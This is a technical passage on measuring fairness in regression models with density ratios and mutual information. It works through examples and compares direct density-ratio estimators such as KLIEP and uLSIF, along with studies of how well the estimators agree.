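If both groups are normal with the same variance, and their means are d standard deviations apart, then χ² = exp(d²) − 1. Nielsen and Nock (2013) derive this formula in *On the Chi square and higher-order Chi distances for approximating f-divergences*. When d = 1, χ² is 1.718, and *On power chi expansions of f-divergences* (2019) reports the same value.

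In the exam example, S1 has a variance of 50 in each group, and the group means are 10 points apart. So d² is 100/50 = 2, χ² is 6.39, and the mean independence ratio is 1 + 0.5 × 6.39 = 4.19. Among students with the same mark, the group means are 5 points apart and the variance is 25, so d² is 1 and the mean separation ratio is 1.86. The other values are calculated the same way.

| | Mean independence ratio | Mean separation ratio | Mean sufficiency ratio |
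|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 4.19 | 1.86 | 1 |
| S2 | 1.32 | 1 | 1.32 |
| S3 | 1 | 1.86 | 4.19 |

The identity that links the information gaps doesn't hold for mean ratios. For S1, the mean ratios for independence and sufficiency exceed 1 by a total of 3.19, while those for the target and separation exceed 1 by a total of 1.72.

### Whether opposite deviations can cancel

With exact densities, a model that is clearly unfair to both groups in equal amounts can't appear fair when the ratios are averaged, although Steinberg and colleagues warn that it can. The chi-square divergence adds up squared differences, so it is never negative, and it is zero only if the two distributions are the same. The mean ratio is therefore never below 1, and it equals 1 only if the criterion holds.

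For example, suppose 60% of group 1 and 40% of group 0 get a low prediction, and the rest get a high one. The ratio is 1.5 for low predictions and 0.67 for high ones. Its average over group 0 is 1, because the deviations above and below 1 cancel. Its average over group 1 is 1.17, because more of that group gets low predictions. If the groups are the same size, the overall average is 1.08.

The same holds if a violation of separation changes direction. Suppose a model's predictions for group 1 are half a standard deviation too high at low targets and half a standard deviation too low at high targets. If the predictions are normal with equal variances and each group makes up half the people at every target, the ratios average 1.14 at both low and high targets, so the mean separation ratio is also 1.14.

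Opposite deviations cancel if an auditor averages the logarithms of the ratios over everyone. For S1, the logarithms average +1 in group 1 and −1 in group 0, so the overall average is zero even though independence fails.

### Swapping the group labels

If the auditor swaps the group labels, each ratio becomes its reciprocal, but the mean ratio does not become the reciprocal of the old mean. The new mean is 1 + P(A=0) × χ², where χ² is now the divergence of group 0 from group 1.

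Group size alone can greatly change the mean independence ratio. Suppose predictions have the same distributions as in S1, but one group contains 10% of the students. The ratio is 1.64 if the auditor codes the small group as 1, and 6.75 if the large group is coded as 1.

The divergence can also change, because one group's density is in the denominator. In the earlier example with doubled distances, both groups have a mean prediction of 55, but the variance is 50 in group 0 and 200 in group 1. *Practical and Consistent Estimation of f-Divergences* (2019) gives a formula for normal distributions with unequal variances. The divergence is infinite if group 1's variance is at least twice group 0's, because group 0's density then falls too fast in the tails. The exact mean ratio is therefore infinite in this example, but it is 1.26 if the labels are swapped. An auditor who reports a mean ratio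 should say which group was coded as 1, or report both values.

### Why a sample can miss most of the mean

The averaged ratio has no upper limit. The table shows its exact value, along with the mutual information between the prediction and the group, for two equally large groups whose predictions are normally distributed with equal variances.

| Gap between means | Mean ratio | Mutual information |
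|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation | 1.9 | 0.16 bits |
| 2 standard deviations | 28 | 0.49 bits |
| 3 standard deviations | 4,050 | 0.76 bits |

At a gap of three standard deviations, half of the mean ratio of 4,050 comes from members of group 1 who are more than three standard deviations above their own group's mean. About 1 in 740 members of group 1 are that far out, so a sample of 1,000 people with 500 in each group has a 51% chance of including none of them. Samples that include none have a mean ratio of about 2,030 on average, half the true value, even if the auditor knows both densities exactly.

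A sample that contains an extreme person can give an average that is far too high. Someone in group 1 who is four standard deviations above the group's mean has a ratio of 14.65 million. In a sample of 1,000, that person alone adds 14,650 to the average ratio.

This problem affects any average that depends on rare events. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, prove that a sample of N has at least a one-in-four chance of missing an event whose probability is at most 1/N. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, find that the sample size needed for a reliable average of density ratios grows roughly exponentially with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, another measure of how much two distributions differ. For the ratios in group 1, the leading term of this sample size is exp(d²/2), which is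 about 3,000 times as large at five standard deviations as at three.

The sample's own variance may not reveal the problem. If a sample misses the people with the largest ratios, the remaining ratios vary less, so the standard error is too small as well. Chatterjee and Diaconis call the sample variance inherently unreliable as a test of whether such an average has converged.

The same divergence limits the check that weights each person in group 0 by the estimated ratio. *Importance Sampling* (2015) relates the divergence to the effective sample size, which is roughly the number of people in group 0 divided by 1 + χ². With 500 people in group 0, the effective sample size is 68 for S1, but less than one when the gap is three standard deviations.

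Estimating the densities adds another source of error. Suppose the gap is three standard deviations and a logistic regression has the right midpoint but a slope that is 10% too steep. The estimated ratio is then almost four times its true value for someone in group 1 who is three standard deviations above the group's mean.

Almajed and colleagues show how much a few extreme probabilities can matter. They trained a ridge regression model on Communities and Crime and used logistic regression to estimate its mean independence ratio. The group classifier gave 112 communities a probability above 0.999. The researchers then capped the probabilities at three different levels:

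| Highest probability allowed | Estimated mean independence ratio |
|---|---|
| No cap | 79.78 |
| 0.999 | 46.17 |
| 0.99 | 8.19 |
| 0.9 | 0.94 |

The last value is below 1, which is impossible for exact densities. Odds rise faster and faster as a probability increases, so the estimate can fall below 1 only if the classifier's average probability is below group 1's share of the data. Capping high probabilities lowers that average. A cap makes the estimate more stable but also makes it depend heavily on the cap chosen.

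The exact mean has an upper bound only if the groups overlap everywhere. D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017) study this condition for comparisons of treated and untreated people in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates*. Under strict overlap, the probability of being in group 1 always lies between some η > 0 and 1 − η. This limits the density ratio and therefore χ². With groups of equal size and η = 0.1, their bound on χ² is 7.11, so the mean ratio is at most 4.56. But two different normal distributions never have strict overlap, because an extreme enough value makes membership in one group almost certain.

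### Mutual information and its estimates

Mutual information uses the probability of each person's actual group. If a is that group, the three measures are averages over everyone:

independence: I(S;A) = average of log₂ [P(a | s) / P(a)]

separation: I(S;A | Y) = average of log₂ [P(a | y, s) / P(a | y)]

sufficiency: I(Y;A | S) = average of log₂ [P(a | y, s) / P(a | s)]

Steinberg and colleagues estimate them by replacing P(a) with the group's share of the data and the other probabilities with the outputs of the three group classifiers.

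The insurance customer in the earlier example had a probability of being a woman of 0.40 from group sizes alone, 0.50 given the prediction, 0.60 given the actual cost and 0.75 given both. If the customer is a woman, she contributes log₂(0.50/0.40) = 0.32 bits to the independence measure, 0.32 to separation and 0.58 to sufficiency. If the customer is a man, the contributions are −0.26, −0.68 and −1 bits. Individual contributions can be negative, but their average can't be if the probabilities are exact.

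The logarithm limits the effect of very high probabilities. If a person's predicted probability of being in group 1 rises from 0.99 to 0.999, the ratio grows about tenfold, but their contribution to the mutual information rises by only 0.01 bits if they are in group 1. If they are in group 0, the same change lowers their contribution by 3.3 bits, so confident mistakes still have a large effect.

Mutual information stays the same if the group labels are swapped, and it also works for more than two groups. With five groups, an auditor would need ten pairwise ratios for each criterion, but only one mutual information value.

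Steinberg and colleagues normalise each measure by dividing it by its upper limit, which is H(A) for independence, H(A | Y) for separation and H(A | S) for sufficiency. They estimate H(A) from the group sizes, and the other two by averaging −log₂ of the probability the classifier gives to each person's actual group. For independence, a value of 1 means the prediction completely determines the group. For separation, it means the target doesn't fully determine the group by itself, but the target and prediction together do. If the target alone almost determines the group, H(A | Y) is close to zero, and small errors can change the normalised value a lot.

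### How a poor classifier biases the estimates

On held-out data, a poor classifier makes the estimate of I(S;A) too low on average. Suppose two groups are equally large, and 75% of the people with a certain prediction are in group 1. With the right probability, these people contribute an average of

0.75 log₂(0.75/0.5) + 0.25 log₂(0.25/0.5) = 0.19 bits

The average is 0.12 bits if the classifier outputs 0.6 instead, 0.06 if it outputs 0.9, and −0.67 if it outputs 0.99. The logarithmic loss is proper, so no wrong probability can give a higher expected value than the right one. The expected estimate is therefore a lower bound on the true information, as *A Novel Estimator of Mutual Information for Learning to Disentangle Textual Representations* (2021) notes for classifiers that predict an attribute. *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (2019) states that such a bound is exact when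 the modelled probabilities are correct.

The estimates for separation and sufficiency can err in either direction. For separation, the estimate is

(average loss given Y) − (average loss given Y and S)

where the loss is −log₂ of the probability that the classifier gives to the person's actual group. A poor classifier makes its own term too large. If the classifier given Y is poor, the estimate is too high, and if the classifier given both is poor, it is too low. McAllester and Stratos point out that a difference between two such losses is neither an upper nor a lower bound.

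In the exam example, the two classifier failures described earlier each cause one of the two errors. If the mark-only classifier outputs 0.5 for everyone, S2's estimated separation gap is 0.16 bits instead of zero. If the classifier given both the mark and the prediction ignores the prediction, S1's estimated gap is zero instead of 0.13 bits.

McAllester and Stratos also prove that no method can guarantee a large lower bound on mutual information from a modest sample without assumptions about the distribution. With 1,000 records, their limit is about 27 bits. This hardly matters for fairness audits with two groups, because mutual information with the group can't exceed 1 bit.

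Steinberg and colleagues compared the two measures in four simulations of 1,000 people, with 70% in group 1. They used a flexible group classifier and held-out probabilities. Each cell below gives the mean ratio, followed by the normalised mutual information.

| Difference between groups | Independence | Separation | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.03, −0.003 | 1.02, −0.006 | 1.02, −0.006 |
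| Mean prediction | 4.49, 0.27 | 9.71, 0.89 | 6.91, 0.85 |
| Mean target | 1.01, −0.02 | 6.36, 0.84 | 10.03, 0.90 |
| Variance of predictions | 1.17, 0.08 | 1.73, 0.32 | 1.49, 0.26 |

They describe the small negative values as numerical artefacts, which disappear when the classifiers predict on their training records. But a classifier that has fitted chance patterns will naturally predict slightly worse on new records than the group shares do. Using the training records hides this and makes the independence estimate too high.

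The mean separation ratio of 9.71 in the second simulation is probably far too low. The classifier given both numbers identified the group with a balanced accuracy of 99%. If the predictions' noise had the same variance in both groups, that accuracy implies a gap of more than four standard deviations between the groups' average predictions at each target, and an exact mean ratio well over 10 million. Even a typical member of group 1 would have a ratio in the thousands, so the sample's lack of rare people with very high ratios can't explain the whole difference, and the classifiers' probabilities must also have been not close enough to 0 or 1.

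In their second 2020 paper, Steinberg and colleagues tested estimates of mutual information against known values. They simulated 100 scenarios in which the target and prediction were jointly normal within each group, and varied the means, variances and correlations. A fast least-squares classifier, which they had adapted from earlier work for use during training, gave reasonable estimates but was less accurate than slower methods, including a flexible logistic regression.

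### When the two measures disagreed

Steinberg and colleagues also compared the measures on real data. They trained a linear model on the Communities and Crime dataset with a fairness penalty and gradually increased the penalty's weight. The penalty comes from *A Convex Framework for Fair Regression* (Berk, Heidari and colleagues, 2017). It pairs members of one group with members of the other and takes the difference between their predictions, giving more weight to pairs with similar targets. It then averages the weighted differences and squares the result.

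With little weight on the penalty, this is the crime model described earlier, which nearly satisfied sufficiency but not the other two criteria. As the weight rose, the predictions moved closer to their overall mean. Both measures of separation and both measures of independence improved, but the model became less accurate and no longer satisfied sufficiency. This is expected because, as Berk and colleagues note, the penalty is zero for a model that predicts the same number for everyone.

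The mean ratio indicated that the model had reached separation at a lower penalty weight than mutual information did. Steinberg and colleagues attribute the difference to cancellation in the mean ratio, but exact ratios can't cancel in this way.

One possible explanation is scale. If the penalty reduces the gap between two equally large normal groups from 2 standard deviations to 0.5, the mean ratio falls from 28 to 1.14, losing more than 99% of its excess over 1. Mutual information falls by about 91%, from 0.49 bits to 0.04. On a graph that includes the starting values, the mean ratio would look close to its ideal value sooner.

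Estimation error can also lower the estimated mean ratio enough to hide a real violation. This can happen if the classifier given both the prediction and the target underestimates the odds of group 1 relative to the classifier given only the target.

Cancellation does occur in the penalty itself, which Berk and colleagues designed so that higher predictions for group 1 in some pairs can compensate for higher predictions for group 0 in others. If the model's predictions for group 1 are too high in low-crime communities and too low in high-crime ones, the penalty can be zero even though separation fails. Berk and colleagues also propose a version that prevents this by squaring each pair's difference before averaging.

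## What other methods estimate a density ratio directly?

A group classifier estimates a density ratio without estimating the densities. Several other methods fit the ratio itself. Masashi Sugiyama, Taiji Suzuki and Takafumi Kanamori developed or systematised many of them for tasks such as detecting outliers and adapting models to new data. In this section, r(x) = p₁(x) / p₀(x), where x can be the prediction, the target or both.

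### Why one ratio can be easier than two densities

Anyone who knows two densities can calculate their ratio, but the ratio doesn't determine the densities, so estimating both densities first solves a harder problem than necessary. Suppose examiners round marks of 48 and 49 up to 50. Each group's density then has a gap followed by a spike, and a density estimator has to reproduce the gap and the spike. The ratio can stay smooth because the rounding affects both groups alike.

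Kanamori, Hido and Sugiyama (2009), in *A Least-squares Approach to Direct Importance Estimation*, compared estimating the ratio directly with estimating the two densities separately, using simulated normal data with 1 to 20 variables. They drew 1,000 records from the numerator's distribution and 100 from the denominator's, and repeated each test 100 times. When they estimated the densities separately, the error rose sharply with the number of variables. Logistic regression and two of the methods below, KLIEP and uLSIF, tended to have much smaller errors.

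A fairness audit uses only one or two variables, so it has less to gain. Kanamori and colleagues also measured errors only at the denominator's records, but the mean ratio in a fairness audit depends mostly on the numerator's records, where ratios are larger and harder to estimate.

### Matching moments

Since r(x) p₀(x) = p₁(x), weighting each member of group 0 by the ratio gives group 0 the same distribution as group 1. Moment matching searches for such weights. In the exam example, S1 averages 50 in group 0 and 60 in group 1, so the weights must raise group 0's average to 60, which many sets of weights do. Also matching the average square and the average cube rules out some of them, but in general no finite list of averages is enough to determine the weights, as with the finite lists of checks in the Pokémon theorem.

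Kernel mean matching gets around this with a kernel, a function that measures how close two records are. The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel,

K(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)² / (2σ²))

which equals 1 when the records are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The width σ sets how fast it falls. If we place a kernel on every record and average them, we get one curve for each group. The method chooses weights w for group 0's records that bring its curve as close as possible to group 1's, which means minimising

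(1/n₀²) Σ w_j w_k K(x_j, x_k) − (2/(n₀n₁)) Σ w_j K(x_j, x_i)

Here j and k run over group 0, and i runs over group 1. The analyst can also require the weights to be non-negative and to average 1. With a Gaussian kernel, the weights converge to the true ratios as the amount of data grows without limit.

The basic method gives the ratio r only for members of group 0, where its exact average is 1 however unfair the model is. An auditor can still recover the average of r over group 1, because it equals the average of r² over group 0. For example, if 60% of group 1 and 40% of group 0 get a low prediction, r is 1.5 for a low prediction and 0.67 otherwise. The average of r² over group 0 and the average of r over group 1 are then both 1.17.

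A bigger drawback is that the auditor has no good way to choose the kernel width σ. Kernel mean matching doesn't estimate the ratio for new records, so ordinary cross-validation is impossible. Analysts often set σ to the median distance between records, but Kanamori and colleagues see no strong justification for this. The method performed poorly in their simulations, which they attribute to the choice of σ.

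### Fitting a reweighted density

The Kullback-Leibler importance estimation procedure, or KLIEP, treats r(x) p₀(x) as a model of group 1's density and fits it by maximum likelihood. Since p₀ doesn't depend on the fit, KLIEP only has to maximise

average of log r(x) over group 1

subject to r(x) ≥ 0 and an average r(x) of 1 over group 0. The second condition makes the modelled density integrate to 1. Without it, the analyst could improve the fit forever by making r larger everywhere.

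In the example with low and high predictions, KLIEP maximises 0.6 log r(low) + 0.4 log r(high) subject to 0.4 r(low) + 0.6 r(high) = 1. The solution is again r(low) = 1.5 and r(high) ≈ 0.67.

For a continuous prediction, the analyst needs a formula for r, such as a weighted sum of kernels or a log-linear formula. For one variable, the log-linear formula is exp(bx) divided by its average over group 0. It has the same form as the ratio from logistic regression, so it can fit S1 exactly. Sugiyama, Suzuki and Kanamori (2012), in *Density-ratio matching under the Bregman divergence*, compare logistic regression with KLIEP. Logistic regression has the smallest variance in a broad class of estimators when the formula is right and samples are large, but they prefer KLIEP when the formula is wrong, which they expect in practice.

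KLIEP can choose its kernel width by cross-validation. The analyst holds out part of group 1, fits the ratio to the remaining records with each candidate width, and keeps the width with the highest average log ratio on the held-out part. However, the best fit has no closed-form solution, so a computer has to find it iteratively.

### Fitting the ratio by least squares

Least-squares importance fitting, or LSIF, treats the ratio as a curve to fit by regression. Ordinary regression needs observed values of the curve, and nobody observes a density ratio. But the squared error can be rearranged so that the unknown ratio drops out. If r̂ is the estimate, the error averaged over group 0 is

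½ ∫ (r̂ − r)² p₀ dx = ½ ∫ r̂² p₀ dx − ∫ r̂ r p₀ dx + ½ ∫ r² p₀ dx

In the middle term, r p₀ equals p₁. The last term doesn't depend on r̂, so the analyst can ignore it. What remains is

J = ½ (average of r̂² over group 0) − (average of r̂ over group 1)

and both averages can be computed from the records.

Kanamori and colleagues model the ratio as a weighted sum of b kernels:

r̂(x) = θ₁ K(x, c₁) + ... + θ_b K(x, c_b)

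The kernel centres c are up to 100 randomly chosen records from group 1, because the ratio tends to be large where group 1 is common and a curve needs more kernels where it is high.

Let H be the b × b table whose entry in row l and column m is the average of K(x, c_l) K(x, c_m) over group 0. Let h be the list whose entry l is the average of K(x, c_l) over group 1. Then J = ½ θᵀHθ − hᵀθ. Adding a penalty of (λ/2) θᵀθ discourages large weights. Setting the derivative to zero gives Hθ + λθ = h, and so

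θ = (H + λI)⁻¹ h

where I is the identity matrix. This version is called unconstrained LSIF, or uLSIF. It takes only one system of linear equations, but some weights can come out negative. The original LSIF requires non-negative weights and penalises their sum, so it needs an optimisation program. Kanamori and colleagues found a shortcut that computes LSIF's solutions for every λ in one pass, but rounding errors build up along the way, so they recommend uLSIF.

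The analyst chooses σ and λ by cross-validation, fitting r̂ without some of the records, computing J on the records left out, and keeping the pair with the lowest average J. Choosing σ involves the same trade-off as choosing the bump width in kernel density estimation. With uLSIF, a matrix identity gives the result of leaving out each record in turn without refitting. On a grid of nine widths and nine penalties, uLSIF was about five times as fast as logistic regression with kernels and about as accurate.

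If r̂ is 1 everywhere, J is −0.5, so a fit with a higher held-out J is worse than assuming no difference between the groups. The lowest possible value of J is −(1 + χ²)/2, which is −3.7 for the independence ratio of S1. On held-out data, −2J − 1 is therefore, on average, a lower bound on χ². An auditor can use this bound to make a cautious estimate of the mean independence ratio.

### A case with two kernels

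Suppose two students in group 0 have predictions of 50 and 60, and two in group 1 have predictions of 60 and 70. We place kernels at 60 and 70, and set σ = 10 and λ = 0.1. The kernel values are:

| Student | Kernel at 60 | Kernel at 70 |
|---|---|---|
| Group 0, prediction 50 | 0.61 | 0.14 |
| Group 0, prediction 60 | 1 | 0.61 |
| Group 1, prediction 60 | 1 | 0.61 |
| Group 1, prediction 70 | 0.61 | 1 |

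The first two rows give H. Its diagonal entries are (0.61² + 1²)/2 = 0.68 and (0.14² + 0.61²)/2 = 0.19, and the other two are both (0.61 × 0.14 + 1 × 0.61)/2 = 0.34. The last two rows give h, whose entries are both 0.80. After adding λ to the diagonal, the equations are

0.78 θ₁ + 0.34 θ₂ = 0.80

0.34 θ₁ + 0.29 θ₂ = 0.80

Without rounding, the solution is θ₁ = −0.37 and θ₂ = 3.18. The estimated ratio is 0.21 at a prediction of 50, 1.56 at 60 and 2.95 at 70.

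The estimates depend on how the software handles the negative weight. In 2009 Kanamori and colleagues replaced negative weights with zero, while the 2012 paper replaces only negative ratios. No ratio is negative at these three predictions, so the 2012 rule changes nothing and the mean ratio is 1.57. The 2009 rule sets θ₁ to zero, which raises the ratios to 0.43, 1.93 and 3.18 and the mean to 1.86. The ratios in group 0 should average 1, as KLIEP would have forced them to, but they average 0.88 under the 2012 rule and 1.18 under the 2009 rule.

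Estimates far from the data depend almost entirely on the kernel. At a prediction of 90, the fitted ratio is only 0.43, because both kernels are close to zero there. If the four predictions came from S1, the true ratio at 90 would be about 1,100. A logistic regression with the right slope would get this value because its formula keeps rising, but it would rise just as much if the true ratio levelled off. *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* (2026), a survey, describes such least-squares values outside the data as extrapolation rather than estimation.

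### The relative ratio

The ratio of two normal densities can grow without limit. Yamada, Suzuki and colleagues (2011), in *Relative Density-Ratio Estimation for Robust Distribution Comparison*, showed that the largest value of the ratio governs how quickly uLSIF's estimate of the divergence between two distributions converges. They replaced the denominator with a mixture of both densities:

r_α(x) = p₁(x) / (α p₁(x) + (1 − α) p₀(x)), with 0 ≤ α < 1

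Dividing the top and bottom by p₁ gives r_α = 1 / (α + (1 − α)/r). The term (1 − α)/r is positive, so r_α is always below 1/α. For example, with α = 0.25, an ordinary ratio of 10 becomes 3.1 and a ratio of 1,000 becomes 3.99. With α = 0, the relative ratio is the ordinary one.

The fitting method keeps the same list h, but each entry of H becomes α times an average over group 1 plus (1 − α) times the average over group 0. In simulations with 300 records per group, Yamada and colleagues found that estimates tended to improve as α rose, because the curve to fit became smoother. *Distributional Evaluation of Generative Models via Relative Density Ratio* (2025) found that the ratio to an equal mixture was more robust than the ordinary ratio as two normal distributions moved apart.

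But each α defines a different quantity. The table uses the example with low and high predictions and groups of equal size.

| α | Ratio, low prediction | Ratio, high prediction | Mean over everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.50 | 0.67 | 1.08 |
| 0.25 | 1.33 | 0.73 | 1.03 |
| 0.5 | 1.20 | 0.80 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 1.09 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At α = 1, the formula is p₁/p₁, which equals 1 for every model, fair or unfair, so any differences between models come from estimation error. The fit doesn't use group 0's records, because their share of H is zero. The definition by Yamada and colleagues excludes α = 1, but Almajed and colleagues included it, along with 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, when they applied uLSIF to fairness.

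The mean at α = 0.5 is also uninformative here. If π is group 1's share of the data, then for any α

mean relative ratio = 1 + (π − α)(1 − α) ∫ (p₁ − p₀)² / (α p₁ + (1 − α) p₀) dx

When α equals π, the mean is exactly 1 however much the groups differ. When α is above π but below 1, an unfair model has a mean below 1. An auditor who treats higher means as less fair can then rank models backwards.

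Yamada and colleagues avoid this problem by averaging over group 1 alone. Their relative Pearson divergence is half the amount by which that average exceeds 1. For α < 1, it is zero only if the two distributions are the same. In the example with α = 0.5, the average over group 1 is 0.6 × 1.2 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 1.04, so the divergence is 0.02. Its upper limit at this α is 0.5.

If α equals group 1's share, the relative ratio's denominator is the density of x across both groups combined, so by Bayes' rule the ratio is P(A=1 | x) / P(A=1). This is the group classifier's probability for group 1 divided by that group's share, or twice the probability when the two groups are equally large.

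### How Bregman divergences unite the methods

Sugiyama and colleagues show that the methods above and logistic regression all fit the same ratio with different penalties for error. Each penalty comes from a convex function f, one that curves upwards. The tangent to f at the estimate t lies below the curve, and the penalty is the gap between them at the true ratio t*:

f(t*) − f(t) − f′(t)(t* − t)

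This gap is a Bregman divergence. It is zero when the estimate is right and positive otherwise. Its average over group 0 seems to require the true ratio, but the rearrangement that worked for least squares works for every f. Apart from a constant, what remains is

average of [f′(r̂) r̂ − f(r̂)] over group 0 − average of f′(r̂) over group 1

The table shows the penalty for an estimate that is half the true ratio.

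| Method | f(t) | True ratio 1 | True ratio 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSIF and uLSIF | (t − 1)²/2 | 0.125 | 12.5 |
| KLIEP | t log t − t | 0.19 | 1.93 |
| Logistic regression | t log t − (1 + t) log(1 + t) | 0.12 | 0.26 |

Least squares penalises the error at the larger ratio 100 times as much as the error at the smaller one, KLIEP 10 times and logistic regression about twice. Large ratios dominate a mean ratio, which seems to favour least squares for estimating one. But they occur where group 0 has few members, so least squares puts the most weight on the part of the curve with the least data.

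Kernel mean matching belongs with the least-squares methods. It gives the same solution as uLSIF if both use kernels centred on group 0's records and uLSIF has no penalty on its weights.

The link to classification extends beyond logistic regression. *A scaled Bregman theorem with applications* (2016) proves that minimising any suitable loss for class probabilities also minimises a Bregman divergence between the true and estimated density ratios, even with more than two groups.

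With unlimited data and a flexible enough formula, all of these penalties lead to the same ordinary ratio. If two methods give different results for the same model, the data must be limited, the formula or settings must be unsuitable, or one method must be estimating something else, such as a relative ratio.

### Separation and sufficiency from two ratios

An auditor can use any of these methods for all three criteria by fitting one ratio each for s, y and the pairs (s, y). As with classifiers, dividing the ratio for the pairs by the ratio for y gives the separation ratio, and dividing it by the ratio for s gives the sufficiency ratio.

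A kernel on pairs (Y, S) depends on the distance between pairs, so the units of Y and S matter. If Y is in dollars and S is in thousands of dollars, the distance depends almost entirely on Y. Putting both variables on the same scale before fitting avoids this.

Dividing by an estimated ratio is riskier here than with logistic regression, whose odds are never exactly zero. A kernel estimate of the ratio for y can be zero if the software has replaced a negative value with zero, or close to zero if the target is far from every kernel. The separation ratio is then undefined or very large. On the crime data, the separation correlations that Almajed and colleagues report are undefined whenever LSIF or uLSIF is involved, and zero denominators are one possible cause.

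Dividing one relative ratio by another does not generally give the separation ratio or its relative version. The insurance customer has a joint ratio of 4.5 and a ratio for Y of 2.25, so the separation ratio is 2. With α = 0.5, the joint ratio and the ratio for Y become 1.64 and 1.38, and their quotient is 1.18. The relative version of the separation ratio is 1.33. The quotient equals 1 exactly when the separation ratio does, so it can reveal a violation but not measure its size.

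To measure the size, the auditor must first convert each relative ratio back:

r = (1 − α) r_α / (1 − α r_α)

This conversion recovers 4.5 and 2.25, but the converted values no longer have an upper limit. With α = 0.5, relative ratios of 1.98 and 1.99 convert to 99 and 199.

### Groups that barely overlap

Researchers call a wide gap between two distributions a density chasm. According to *Estimating Implicit Expected Log Density Ratios* (2026), the ratio is hard to estimate across such a gap because, when it is extreme almost everywhere, telling a strong estimator from a weak one takes many samples.

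A common remedy is to build a bridge of intermediate distributions. If p_a and p_b lie between the two groups, then

p₁/p₀ = (p₁/p_b) × (p_b/p_a) × (p_a/p₀)

Suppose the groups are normal with equal variances and means three standard deviations apart. The chi-square divergence between them is about 8,100. Two evenly spaced intermediate distributions split the gap into steps of one standard deviation, each with a divergence of 1.72. An analyst can create records for the intermediate distributions by blending predictions from the two groups.

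The bridge can also be continuous. A path of distributions p_t runs from p₀ at t = 0 to p₁ at t = 1, and the log ratio at x is the total change in log p_t(x) along the path. A neural network learns the rate of change, and a numerical solver adds it up, which is slow because the solver must evaluate the network many times. Two papers mainly make path methods faster to use. *Diffusion Secant Alignment for Score-Based Density Ratio Estimation* (2025) trains a network to estimate the change over a whole interval, which removes the need for a solver. *One-Step Score-Based Density Ratio Estimation* (2026) approximates the total change in a single step.

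A third approach, listed in *Density Ratio Estimation with Stein Displacement Fields* (2026), passes both groups' data through the same invertible transformation, then compares them. This leaves the ratio unchanged because the transformation rescales both densities by the same factor at each point. *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026) keeps LSIF's least-squares objective but replaces the kernels with a neural network and adds constraints on its calibration and on the average squared ratio.

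None of this supplies the missing records. In the three-step bridge, the analyst fits p_a/p₀ on records near group 0 but must evaluate it for members of group 1, most of whom are far from those records. *Estimating Implicit Expected Log Density Ratios* raises this objection to intermediate distributions. The extrapolation works if the log ratio of each step is a straight line, as it is for normal distributions with equal variances. With Gaussian kernels, the extrapolation would fail as it did at a prediction of 90.

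*Flow-Based Density Ratio Estimation for Intractable Distributions with Applications in Genomics* (2026) acknowledges that its method may perform poorly when distributions don't overlap. It suggests drawing a histogram of the estimated log ratios for each group. If the two histograms don't overlap, the groups probably share too few values for a reliable estimate.

Bridging methods were designed for data such as gene activity in cells, which is harder to work with than an audit's one or two columns. The comparison of fairness estimators by Almajed and colleagues covers logistic regression, LSIF and uLSIF but no bridging method, so it provides no evidence that bridges would improve an audit.

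## Do the estimators agree with each other and with known answers?

Almajed and colleagues found in two studies, published in 2024 and 2025, that different estimators often rank the same models in different orders on real data. On simulated data with known answers, most of the group classifiers they tested came close to the right order. Some of the disagreement on real data comes from estimation error, and some comes from the methods measuring different quantities.

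In both studies, the researchers trained 22 models, including random forests, support-vector machines and neural networks, on each of the three public datasets. They scored every model with several methods and calculated the Spearman correlation between each pair of methods. This correlation is 1 if two methods put the 22 models in the same order, −1 if one order is the reverse of the other, and near 0 if the orders are unrelated. With 22 models, values between about −0.42 and 0.42 are statistically indistinguishable from zero.

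### Rival measures of independence

The 2024 study compared the mean independence ratio, estimated with logistic regression, with three other measures.

One measure comes from *Fair Regression* (Agarwal, Dudík and Wu, 2019), which rounds every prediction down to a grid. At each grid value, it compares the share of a group's predictions at or above that value with the share for everyone, and takes the largest difference. Because the predictions themselves are rounded, no larger difference can occur at a threshold between grid values.

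Another measure, from Chzhen and colleagues, is the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance between the two groups. The two measures differ only by a factor that is the same for every model on a dataset. If group 1 makes up a share π of the data, its gap from the whole population is 1 − π times its gap from group 0. Both measures therefore put the models in the same order, apart from rounding.

The remaining measure is maximal correlation, which Mary, Calauzènes and El Karoui applied to fairness in 2019. It is the highest correlation between any transformation of the prediction and any transformation of the group. It ranges from 0 to 1 and is 0 only under independence. With two groups, its square is the variance of P(A=1 | s) across people, divided by π(1 − π).

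Researchers have also proposed many simpler measures. *General procedure to measure fairness in regression problems* (Suárez Ferreira, Slavkovik and Casillas, 2025) lists the difference between average predictions, the correlation between prediction and group, and the Mann-Whitney statistic, which counts how often a member of one group has a higher prediction than a member of the other. The paper uses the difference between averages in its tests on 11 datasets. In the earlier example with doubled distances, all three measures miss the difference in spread, while the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance is 0.16.

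Other proposals compare errors instead of predictions. Agarwal and colleagues also study bounded group loss, which requires the average error in every group to stay below a chosen limit. A model can meet that limit and still violate all three criteria.

### How the measures ranked 22 models

The table gives the Spearman correlations for independence from the 2024 study.

| Measures compared | Law School | Crime | Insurance |
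|---|---|---|---|
| Grid gap and Kolmogorov-Smirnov | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Grid gap and maximal correlation | 0.96 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov and maximal correlation | 0.96 | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| Grid gap and mean ratio | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.42 |
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov and mean ratio | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.44 |
| Maximal correlation and mean ratio | 0.97 | 0.71 | 0.22 |

For separation, the study compared only the mean ratio and a version of maximal correlation that takes the target into account. The correlation between these two measures was 0.86 on Law School, 0.64 on Crime and −0.17 on Insurance.

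Both measures compute nearly the same number from the same records and so share sampling error, which means their near-perfect agreement in the first row is not evidence that either is accurate.

Almajed and colleagues (2025) summarised these results as showing that the density-ratio method frequently agreed poorly with all the others. That is true of the Insurance data, but on the crime data the mean ratio's ranking is closer than maximal correlation's to the rankings from the two threshold measures.

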